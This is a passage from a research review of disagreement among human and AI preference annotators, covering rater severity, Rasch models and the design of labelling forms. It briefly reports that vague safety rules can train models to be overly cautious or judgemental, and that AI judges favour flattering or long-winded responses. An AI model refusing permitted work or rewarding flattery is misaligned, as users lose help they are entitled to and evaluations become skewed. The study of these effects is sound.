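Yeh and colleagues assigned the causes themselves, and they don't report how often two people working separately would have assigned the same one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements from two other preference datasets into ten categories, and three of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 examples. Their kappa was 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, so they still disagreed a fair amount even though they were trying to be consistent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also allowed several causes per pair, because often more than one applied. The shares that Yeh and colleagues report add up to 100%, which suggests that they chose one cause for each case, even where a strict annotator also had different priorities.

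The annotators also did not label any pair twice, so some of the conflicts could be unstable judgements that would have come out differently a week later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should rule this out before they treat a label as a preference. When they removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently in two other datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The written reasons are slight evidence of stable judgement, since someone who can explain a label probably didn't choose it at random, but people can also think of a reason after they have chosen.

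Finally, the responses came from early models and were often poor. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* examined about 4,200 of the "chosen" responses in the harmlessness data, meaning those that workers did not pick when asked for the more harmful reply. The auditors rated 43.7% of them harmful, 44.5% unhelpful (for example, because the model repeated the question or produced nonsense), and only 11.8% acceptable. When both responses are this weak, annotators must repeatedly decide whether a bad answer is bad enough to reject. Most responses from a current model would probably meet most people's thresholds on ordinary questions, and disagreements might be more about style, so the 37% may not apply to newer data.

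### What later work supports

There seems to be no direct replication of the relabelling. Two of the same researchers followed it up in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which addresses one weakness of the committee by rebuilding it from six high-scoring reward models that they describe as "non-contaminated". They used the new committee's votes to clean four preference datasets, including Anthropic's. They did not have people relabel the pairs again, so the follow-up doesn't help explain why annotators disagree.

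The finding that both responses are often bad has the best independent support. The auditors judged that in 43.7% of their sample, the worker chose a harmful response only because the alternative was worse, which means both were harmful. Their standard was probably stricter than the Wisconsin annotators'. They found 88% of the chosen responses either harmful or unhelpful, while "both are bad" covered about a quarter of the Wisconsin sample. Even if all those pairs came from the harmlessness data, they would make up only half of the harmlessness pairs. The two teams found very different failure rates in the same dataset, but the comparison is rough, because the auditors judged single responses from a random sample and some annotators may consider an unhelpful reply to a harmful request perfectly fine.

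One result in the audit counts against strictness as a general explanation. The auditors labelled 400 of the responses a second time and got a kappa of 0.50, with almost the same number of responses in each category as before. If the second round had been stricter overall, noticeably more responses should have been labelled harmful, but the count was 162 in one round and 170 in the other. The annotators mostly disagreed about particular responses, in both directions. One annotator found a lukewarm answer about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful and another found it acceptable, which may have more to do with their opinions of the answer than with how strict they are. However, individual annotators could still differ in strictness without changing the totals much if strict and lenient annotators took part in both rounds.

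Zhang and colleagues list ten causes of disagreement, but differing thresholds aren't among them. The most common cause in both of their datasets was verbosity, which played a part in 38% of disagreements in one and 44% in the other. They come closest to strictness when they remark that annotators may differ over how much an error matters. The omission is only weak evidence against the Wisconsin finding, because their method would have missed most threshold cases. They selected pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better, and on a single scale strictness can't produce that kind of disagreement. One dataset offered a tie option that didn't distinguish two good responses from two bad ones. In the other, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and the researchers subtracted one score from the other, so a strict annotator's 2 and 1 gave the same result as a lenient annotator's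 5 and 4.

The clearest later sign that people can differ in severity while agreeing on order comes from ratings of prompts and single responses rather than preference comparisons. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked four annotators with experience of disability to rate 175 prompts for harm on a five-point scale. The annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). When they labelled model responses as harmful or safe, the average pairwise kappa was only 0.31, as one would expect if they drew the line in different places. The near-perfect correlation is between averages for whole categories, though, which hide disagreements about individual items. The annotators also tended to give their highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, so at least some of the difference in severity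 came from their experience rather than a general habit of marking harshly.

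## Telling strictness apart from other causes of disagreement

The cause of a disagreement is rarely clear from a single conflict. But strictness is a habit, so it should show up across many responses. Detecting it requires having the same group of annotators rate the same set of responses, then estimating how much of each rating comes from the response and how much from the annotator.

Exam marking has the same problem, since a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on which examiner read the essay. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, call an examiner's general harshness *rater severity* and estimate it from many marks.

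### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's model of test answers. It describes the choice between two neighbouring points on a rating scale:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives rating k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the rating just below. The other terms are:

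- θ, the quality of the response.
- ρ, the severity of the rater.
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion, since responses may find it harder to score well on accuracy than on fluency.
- τ_k, the size of the step from rating k−1 to rating k.

The left side is the log-odds of the higher rating. At zero the two ratings are equally likely, and each extra unit (a logit) multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

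Suppose two raters use a three-point scale: 1 for unacceptable, 2 for acceptable and 3 for excellent. The lenient rater has a severity of −1 and the strict rater has a severity of 1. Response A has quality 1 and response B has quality 0. The criterion difficulty is 0, and the two steps are −1 and 1. For the step from unacceptable to acceptable, the lenient rater's log-odds for A are 1 − (−1) − 0 − (−1) = 3. Repeating this for each step and turning the results into probabilities gives:

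| Rater and response | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Excellent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, A | 1% | 27% | 72% | 2.7 |
| Lenient, B | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.4 |
| Strict, A | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.0 |
| Strict, B | 47% | 47% | 6% | 1.6 |

Both raters tend to score A higher than B. But the lenient rater's average for B is above the strict rater's average for A, so if the strict rater scored only A and the lenient rater scored only B, a developer would probably conclude that B is better.

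If the scale has only two points, acceptable and unacceptable, the model has a single step. An annotator's strictness threshold, with some random error around it, is the quality ρ + δ + τ, at which they are equally likely to accept or reject a response. Everyone who applies the same criterion shares δ and τ, so the difference between two annotators' thresholds equals the difference in their severity.

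Severity can be estimated without knowing how good any response is. Take the responses that one annotator accepts and the other rejects. For any such response, the odds that the lenient annotator is the one who accepted it are

e^(θ − ρ_lenient) / e^(θ − ρ_strict) = e^(ρ_strict − ρ_lenient)

and the quality θ has dropped out. If two annotators split over 40 responses, and the lenient one accepted 35 of them while the strict one accepted 5, the estimated difference in severity is log(35/5), or about 1.9 logits. If the splits had instead gone 20 each way, the estimate would be zero. The annotators would disagree just as often, but strictness in general couldn't be the reason.

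Separating strictness from response quality requires raters to score some of the same responses. If one group of raters scores only responses that nobody else scores, low marks could mean harsh raters or bad responses. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) therefore recommends several ratings per response, for example three to five, and overlap between raters. Even then, a rater's severity is meaningful only relative to that of other raters. Analysts often set the panel's average severity to zero, so a panel made up entirely of lenient raters would look normal.

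### Why comparisons hide severity, and where it comes back

In the example, the lenient rater's log-odds for the first step are 3 for A and 2 for B. The strict rater's are 1 and 0. Each rater's difference is 1, because severity cancels like any other constant added to both scores:

(θ_A − ρ − δ − τ_k) − (θ_B − ρ − δ − τ_k) = θ_A − θ_B

The cancellation is only approximate with average scores. The lenient rater puts A 0.3 points ahead and the strict rater puts it 0.4 ahead, because the lenient rater's scores bunch up at the top of the scale.

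The four-label scheme shows both sides of this. Let the same two raters accept or reject each response independently, with a single step of 0, and name a winner only when they accept one and reject the other:

| Rater | A is better | B is better | Both are good | Both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 24% | 9% | 64% | 3% |
| Strict | 37% | 13% | 13% | 37% |

When they name a winner, the lenient and strict raters each choose A 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a one-point lead.

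Acceptability labels can reveal a constant difference in severity between annotators, which forced choices can't. Severity also matters when a developer applies a cut-off, such as discarding every response that an annotator marks as harmful, because more responses will be discarded if the annotator is strict. It matters too when different people score the two responses, or when annotators are strict about harm in particular. In the latter case, a harm limit can rule out one response and not the other, so subtracting the overall scores won't remove its effect.

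### Severity among human raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data that OpenAI collected to evaluate summarisation systems. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers, on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. In their notation, a larger ρ means a harsher rater. The model also gives each rater their own category steps, so it can distinguish a harsh rater from one who merely avoids the ends of the scale.

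Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. On raw averages, the best RLHF-trained model ranked third among the models. After adjustment for rater severity, two RLHF-trained models ranked first and second, ahead of the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to the severe raters, including Rater 10, who had scored the leading model.

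This explanation isn't fully convincing. They report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on. A harsh rater would then lower every system's average by about the same amount, so correcting for harshness should leave the ranking mostly unchanged. The new order may come more from the adjustment for how raters used the scale. It may also come from fitting the model separately for each system, which they did because they couldn't estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. They call the analysis a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that these raters differed in severity than that the two RLHF-trained models wrote the best summaries.

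### Severity among language models that act as judges

Developers often ask language models to rate responses in place of people. A model can score thousands of items several times each, so its strictness is much easier to measure than a person's.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient, averaging 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, averaging 189 points below. Yet all 12 models correlated about equally well with the human marks, at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation could not have told how strict it was.

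Because every model scored every essay repeatedly, Sunkavalli could also divide up the variation in the scores:

| Source of variation | Share | What it roughly corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 56.7% | differences in quality |
| Judges | 16.7% | general severity |
| Particular judges with particular essays | 14.3% | differing criteria or readings |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 7.8% | inconsistency |
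| Essay questions | 3.5% | some questions yielding better essays |
| Particular judges with particular questions | 1.0% | severity that depends on the question |

Judges, alone or in combination, and repeated scoring account for about 40% of the variation, and general severity makes up about two fifths of that. A similar breakdown would be useful for preference data, but the proportions probably don't carry over to people. In a second set of 1,400 English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient model was 15% to 33%. The gap among untrained crowdworkers might fall anywhere between these figures. Much of the inconsistency also came from a randomness setting that Sunkavalli chose for the models.

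Severity had a large effect on pass/fail results. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under human marking but failed under one strict model. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate the model's average offset and added it back to the model's scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The offset was only part of the problem, since the model also disagreed with people about which essays were good. Correcting for severity did not change the ranking of the judges by more than chance could explain, though the test could only have detected fairly large changes.

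*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model separately to eight human raters and 17 small language models. Both groups rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The paper doesn't report each rater's strictness (ρ), but it does show how much disagreement remains after adjusting for strictness. The typical gap between a rating and the Rasch model's prediction was 0.89 points for people and 0.83 for language models, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

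Only some of that is random error, because the two groups had trouble with different things. The language models' ratings were furthest from prediction on whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, while people's were furthest off on coherence. This makes sense if checking facts and judging coherence are different skills, but it is hard to explain by strictness.

### When severity is not one number

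*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), a study of hate speech, uses the opposite sign convention, which makes it easy to misread. It used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. A higher rating means a more hateful comment, so a rater with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful and is therefore more lenient about harm.

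Nine language models were all stricter about harm than the median person, with severities from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B (lower means stricter). Compared with a rater with a severity of zero, GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.2 times as high, and Llama's about 3.6 times. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more lenient (a correlation of 0.52).

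These averages hide differences between questions. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than their overall severity predicted to say that it dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 88% of both people and models said that one comment about violent acts against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally. If so, people and models disagree about what the questions mean, and a single severity figure would wrongly count that disagreement as strictness or leniency.

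Severity also depended on whom a comment targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and mostly flagged comments about gay people less readily. A person with the same pattern would be strict about some topics and lenient about others, as some annotators in *DisaBench* seemed to be.

The way questions are asked can also change a rater's severity estimate. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the ten questions to the models one at a time, Llama's severity went from −1.27 to −0.11, which made it the most lenient of the models they retested. Most of the other models' estimates changed much less. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol moved four models' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. A severity estimate therefore describes a rater using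 a particular form and may not hold when the form changes.

A rater's strictness can also vary with the quality of the work. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because essays with very low human marks include some that the human marker was too hard on. A check that avoided this problem still found that models compressed the range of scores in two of four sets of English essays, but it found no compression in the third and the reverse in the fourth. A rater who compresses the range keeps two responses in the same order but shrinks the gap between their scores, so subtraction no longer removes the whole effect.

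The plain Rasch model doesn't allow for any of this. It treats all raters as equally consistent and each rater's severity as constant, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Their extended version gives each rater a separate severity for each criterion (β, where larger means harsher), a bias for or against each person being rated, and a measure of how much those biases vary. It also lets a rating depend on who was rated just before. The extra terms help separate causes, but each one takes more data to estimate, and a severity that varies by criterion starts to look like a difference in priorities.

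### Disagreement about which response is better

Annotators often disagree on the winner even when they have to name one, whereas they would usually agree if strictness were the main cause of conflict. Zhang and colleagues looked at two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs. Preferences diverged in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

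Their ten causes, from a hand-labelled sample of each dataset, were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
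| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because many disagreements had more than one cause. Strictness isn't a separate category, but it may have contributed to some of these disagreements.

The clearest candidates for disagreements caused by strictness are pairs where one response complies and the other refuses. In one pair, a user designing a video game about overthrowing the US government asks which concepts to include, and one response refuses while the other answers. An annotator with a very low tolerance for harm would pick the refusal, and a more lenient one would pick the helpful answer. In another pair, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response lists some while the other says there are none. But annotators might also label these pairs differently because they disagree about the facts, such as whether a game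 could help anyone overthrow a government, or about how much weight harm deserves.

Strictness is much less likely to explain disagreement over pairs in which both responses refuse. In MultiPref, these were four times as common as pairs in which only one did. If neither response contains anything dangerous, both should pass most people's harm limits, and the disagreement is probably about tone or whether a refusal should offer some other help. Strictness doesn't explain the capabilities example well either. A user writes a sum in garbled spelling, and one response says it can't evaluate the expression while the other tries to interpret it. Preferring the first would be odd on any scale of helpfulness, though someone might value its caution.

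Disagreements over errors are harder to classify. One annotator may miss a mistake that another catches, so they disagree about the content. If both notice it, a strict annotator may reject the response while a lenient one forgives the mistake because the rest is better than the alternative. Zhang and colleagues don't count these two cases separately.

Safety, comply-or-refuse and errors together played a part in at most 35% of the MultiPref disagreements and 28% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Strictness probably explains only some of these. It could also contribute to disagreements in other categories, for example if one annotator requires a certain amount of detail and another accepts less and prefers the shorter answer. Still, different tastes in length and format are a simpler explanation for most of the disagreements in the table.

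### Annotators who disagree with themselves

An annotator who contradicts their own earlier ratings will also contradict other people's. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

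The second figure overstates the problem. Four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs differed in meaning, and one prompt in each deserved a higher harm rating, so a gap of 15 points could be sensible. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of ratings were still more than 15 points apart, and 17% were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. In PRISM, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Neither pattern looks like strictness, since a strict rater would have been strict each time.

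Inconsistent annotators can nonetheless appear lenient. In PluriHarms, annotators with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Careless answering alone could cause this. If most prompts are quite harmful, a careful person's ratings will be high, while someone who clicks at random will average about 50 and seem tolerant of harm. Alternatively, people with lenient views may be less settled in them. Either way, a developer who removes inconsistent annotators will probably end up with a stricter panel.

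Rasch analysts separate strictness from inconsistency by checking how well the model predicts a rater's scores. A strict rater's scores are low but predictable from the rater's severity and the quality of the response, while an inconsistent rater's scores are often far from the prediction. The check divides a rater's squared prediction errors by the size the model expects, so a ratio near 1 is normal. Cong and colleagues flagged raters whose ratio fell below 0.5 or above 1.5. A high ratio can come from carelessness or from steadily applying different criteria from the rest of the panel. Repeated items help distinguish these causes because only the careless rater changes their answers.

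Experts don't necessarily agree any better. When mental health experts rated AI responses, their intraclass correlation on one factor was 0.087. This is very low, since an intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated. But the statistic has two versions, which treat strictness differently. Suppose a strict rater gives three responses 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. The version that measures consistency is 1, because the raters agree on every difference between responses. The version that measures absolute agreement is 0.33. Low absolute agreement might therefore come entirely from strictness, while low consistency means that the raters disagree about which responses are better, or that the responses hardly differ.

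### The data that would settle it

Each cause leaves a different pattern, provided that the dataset records enough to see it:

| Cause | What to look for | What the dataset needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | One annotator accepts fewer responses across the board but mostly picks the same winners | Annotator identities, shared items, and a separate rating of each response beside the comparison |
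| Different criteria | Annotators pick different winners, and their choices follow some feature such as length | Annotator identities and ratings on several criteria |
| Inconsistency | Annotators change their own answers | Repeated items, some of them reworded |
| A missed fact or error | The disagreement goes away once both annotators know about it | Written reasons, or a chance to revise the label |

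Annotator identities are easy to record, since a project only has to keep an anonymous code beside each label. Without these codes, nobody can tell whether ten harsh labels came from one strict person or ten different people. Separate ratings for each response, like those in HelpSteer2, also matter because a strict annotator marks both responses down, so the strictness cancels out when they compare the two.

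The four-label scheme is only a partial substitute, because a named winner doesn't show whether the other response was acceptable. This ambiguity would disappear if annotators accepted or rejected each response and then named a winner, even when they had accepted both or rejected both. Repeating a small share of the pairs a week later would show how stable their answers are.

Annotators also need to judge many of the same responses, because only their disagreements help estimate the difference in severity. In the earlier example, with 40 disagreements divided 35 to 5, the estimated difference of 1.9 logits has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 2.9. Two annotators who agree on 80% of responses would both have to judge the same 200 responses to produce 40 disagreements.

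## How the labelling form and the instructions move the threshold

Few preference datasets contain enough information to distinguish strictness from other causes of disagreement. Developers usually choose a labelling form for speed or to suit a training method, and that choice determines how much the data reflects an annotator's strictness. The written instructions also change how annotators use the form.

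### One pair on five forms

For the earlier pair, with qualities 5 and 4, 40% of annotators accepted both responses, 20% accepted only A and 40% accepted neither. Suppose the annotators check acceptability before comparing whenever the form allows it.

| Form | Lenient annotator (threshold 3) | Strict annotator (threshold 6) | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | A, or a random winner | 100% or 68% |
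| One tie option | tie | tie | 68% |
| "Both are good" and "both are bad" | both are good | both are bad | 36% |
| Graded preference without ties | A is slightly better | A is slightly better, or a random winner | 100% or 68% on the winner |
| Accept or reject each response | accepts both | rejects both | 52% on each response |

The 100% figure applies if annotators who reject both responses still compare them carefully, and the 68% figure applies if they pick at random. The annotators and the responses are the same in every row, so a low agreement rate may only mean that the form lets people express more.

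When the form has a single tie option, the lenient and the strict annotator both choose "tie", for opposite reasons, while a colleague whose threshold is 4.5 chooses A. The labels therefore reveal the smaller differences in strictness but not the largest, which is between the lenient and the strict annotator.

### Forced choice when both responses fail

If strict annotators reject both responses but are forced to choose and pick arbitrarily, their votes look the same as any others in the data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way labels can show which response a group prefers without showing what the disagreement consists of. For example, A could get 60% of the votes because 60% of annotators firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, because everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it six times in ten, or because 20% prefer A and the other 80% find both responses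 unacceptable and flip a coin. Asking the same annotator twice and allowing abstentions both help to distinguish these cases.

Some developers forbid ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators scored each response and then had to pick the better one unless both were very bad. The researchers wanted to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. There is some evidence that this worked, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

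Part of that consistency may come from the instructions, though. The guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter response when two are otherwise tied. This makes the choice between tied responses predictable instead of random, and a reward model trained on these labels could overestimate how much people like brevity. Some annotators still wrote in their explanations that the two responses were equally good.

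*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave language models acting as judges pairs of responses matched in quality and allowed ties, but the models tended to pick a winner anyway. When comparing responses, they also favoured assertive, long-winded or flattering ones, although they were told to assess only how well each response followed instructions. People who reject both responses might choose between them based on similar features, but the experiment tested only models.

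### Ties and "both" labels

A tie option means annotators don't have to pick arbitrarily between responses they consider equal, but projects define ties differently. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual ideas from text-only models, uses "tie" for responses that are similarly strong or similarly weak, or whose advantages cancel out. Annotators are not allowed to choose it just because they are unsure, and they have a separate flag for faulty items. Ties should therefore mostly exclude uncertainty and faulty items, but they don't show whether an annotator thought the responses were good or bad.

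*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), which compares explanations of implicit misogyny, adds a "none" option for when every explanation is wrong. Its "tie" option still covers both similarly good and similarly flawed explanations, so it hides differences in how strictly annotators judge flaws short of outright error. The form in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) also separates "tie" from "both fail".

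The annotators in *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, could mark a tie as "both good" or "both bad". Their instructions were to use ties sparingly and to choose the response that followed the guidelines better, even if it didn't follow all of them. In effect, annotators compare the responses first, so their strictness affects only the pairs they can't separate.

The instructions also conflict when both responses fail but one fails less badly. Annotators are told to use ties sparingly, which favours naming a winner, but the definition of "both bad" covers any pair in which neither response can fulfil the task. Two annotators with the same threshold could therefore reasonably give different labels. A low rate of "both bad" also does not show that most responses were acceptable.

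### "Neither response is valid"

On NVIDIA's form, annotators choose among six grades of preference, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, or answer "neither response is valid". The guidelines reserve that last label for egregious failures. If both responses could be improved but neither contains a critical error, annotators must name a winner. In the worked example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day.

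This sets the threshold low, so moderately strict and lenient annotators should both name a winner for most pairs. Annotators still have to use judgement, because the guidelines also say to use the label if neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer, and a strict annotator could apply that to quite ordinary failures.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor dataset, ties the label to a score. Annotators rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and may answer "neither response is valid" only if both scores are 1 or 2. The guidelines describe a 2 as borderline but still usable in a small way. This rule makes the label consistent with the scores, but strictness can still affect the scores. A strict annotator who gives both responses a 2 is allowed to reject the pair, while a lenient annotator who gives them a 3 is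 not.

It is hard to tell how often annotators called both responses invalid. In HelpSteer2-Preference, under 10% of samples had fewer than three usable annotations, because annotators had either skipped the task or used that label. The share of pairs that at least one annotator rejected could be higher, since a pair with five annotators could lose two labels and still have three.

The two projects treat rejected pairs very differently:

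- HelpSteer2-Preference drops the "neither" labels themselves and can keep the pair if other annotators named a winner.
- HelpSteer3-Preference drops the whole pair if even one annotator chose "neither".

Under the HelpSteer3 rule, one very strict annotator can remove a pair on which everyone else agreed. If annotators each rejected 5% of pairs independently, the rule would remove 14% of pairs with three annotators and 23% of pairs with five. The actual loss is probably smaller, because annotators tend to reject the same bad pairs.

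Both projects also filter out wide disagreement. They code preferences from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and keep the three annotations closest to one another. They discard the pair if those three span more than two points, and otherwise average them and round to the nearest whole number. For example, they would discard a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three ratings (−1, 2 and 3) span four points.

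In HelpSteer2-Preference, the limit on spread removed 10% of tasks. A further 22% of samples averaged zero, and the researchers left them out of training because they considered the preference too uncertain. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the limit on spread and 0.878 after the removal of zeros. Removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so the raw figure is a better guide to how well the annotators shared a standard, although Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take the rise as a sign of reliable data.

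HelpSteer3-Preference includes the zero-average pairs in its public release, so anyone who trains on the data has to decide how to handle them. For these pairs, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* uses the first response as both "chosen" and "rejected", so they provide no training signal about which response is better.

### Grades and separate ratings

When preferences are graded, each annotator must also decide how large a difference makes one response "much better". In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly gave clear preferences, while those from another, Translated, gave more hedged ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to judge more boldly, or that the multilingual prompts given to Translated were easier and produced responses that differed less.

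Neither explanation is enough alone. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where mild preferences dominated, and the coding prompts drew strong preferences even though they came from the same source as the multilingual ones. The guidelines had changed between the two datasets, which may also have mattered.

Mild grades are less stable than strong ones. In the repeated comparisons from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 73.9% of "much better" choices kept the same winner, compared with 58.6% of "slightly better" choices.

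Scoring each response separately records strictness most directly, but *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found that its annotators agreed less on rankings built from such scores than on rankings built from comparisons. One reason may be that a five-point scale produces many ties.

A labelling form can collect both scores and preferences. *Command A* (2025), on a language model for businesses, describes evaluations in which annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, could mark common failures, and then stated a preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The scores show which annotators are strict, while the preferences show how an annotator ranked two responses even if they received the same score. However, the developers calculated the final win rate from the preferences alone, counting each tie as half a win, so it doesn't show whether annotators found the responses acceptable.

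### Bringing annotators' thresholds closer together

Worked examples are the easiest way to align annotators. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include at least one for each strength of preference, with an explanation. An example shows where only one case falls on the scale, so annotators have to guess which other cases it applies to.

In calibration rounds, annotators also discuss the cases they disagree on. The two annotators in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, both authors, went through their disagreements, clarified the guidelines and then relabelled the disputed items separately. Labels from a second round should agree more, but a reader can't tell from them whether the annotators came to share a standard or one deferred to the other.

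Another approach is to ask narrower questions. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, six annotators labelled the same 100 responses as either "refusal" or "compliance". Their average kappa was 0.905, compared with 0.46 in the Wisconsin relabelling of Anthropic's data, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The advantage of a narrow question is that annotators only have to say what the response does, and the developer decides whether that is acceptable. Checkboxes for particular faults work similarly. HelpSteer3 annotators, for example, tick a box if a response contains incorrect information or an unwarranted refusal.

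Developers can also define specific points on the scale. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety dataset for models that handle images as well as text. It scores harmlessness from −3 to 3, with negative scores for harmful responses. The paper's prompt for an AI judge assigns 0 to every bare refusal, such as "I can't answer this question", but its main text allows 0 or 1 for basic refusals. Higher scores require reasons or guidance that discourage harm.

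Without such a rule, a judge who is very strict about harm might give a bare refusal the top score because it contains nothing dangerous. The rule also gives the scale a meaningful zero, which comparisons lack. But the same prompt forbids ties when the judge names the safer response, so a judge who sees two bare refusals must score both 0 and still pick one as safer.

The researchers also wrote descriptions of minor, moderate and severe harm for each type of image. Under "dangerous behaviour", skateboarding in a park is minor, parkour at dangerous heights is moderate, and cliff jumping without safety gear is severe. These examples are harder to apply to activities they don't mention, such as climbing a tree.

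### Written rules and AI judges

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) write in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that OpenAI wanted more detailed rules because, when safety instructions are vague, annotators may fall back on personal biases and the trained model may become overly cautious or judgemental. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses that gave users who mentioned self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people outside the US. Correcting such a problem often means collecting new labels.

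In the hotline example, the annotators seem to have overlooked where users might live, so it isn't really about strictness. Excessive caution is a better example of it. A model trained only on helpfulness data scored 95.8 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, while one trained with human safety labels scored 91.7. Strict annotators could have caused the lower score, but Mu and colleagues didn't measure how strict individual annotators were.

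Their alternative breaks a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental". Written rules say which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and training adds the results to the ordinary reward:

R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

R_rm is the reward model's score, φ_i is a feature such as the estimated probability that statement i is true, and w_i is that feature's weight. Models trained this way scored 97.1 on the combined measure.

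A written threshold still depends on the reader's judgement. Suppose a judgemental tone has a weight of −2. If the grading model assigns a 90% probability that a response is judgemental, the response loses 1.8 points. A grader that reserves "judgemental" for a harsher tone might assign a probability of 30%, and the same response would lose only 0.6 points.

Graders also vary in competence. Across four model sizes, average accuracy on the statements rose from 44%, which is worse than guessing, to 94%. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the grading prompts on the same 518 hand-labelled responses.

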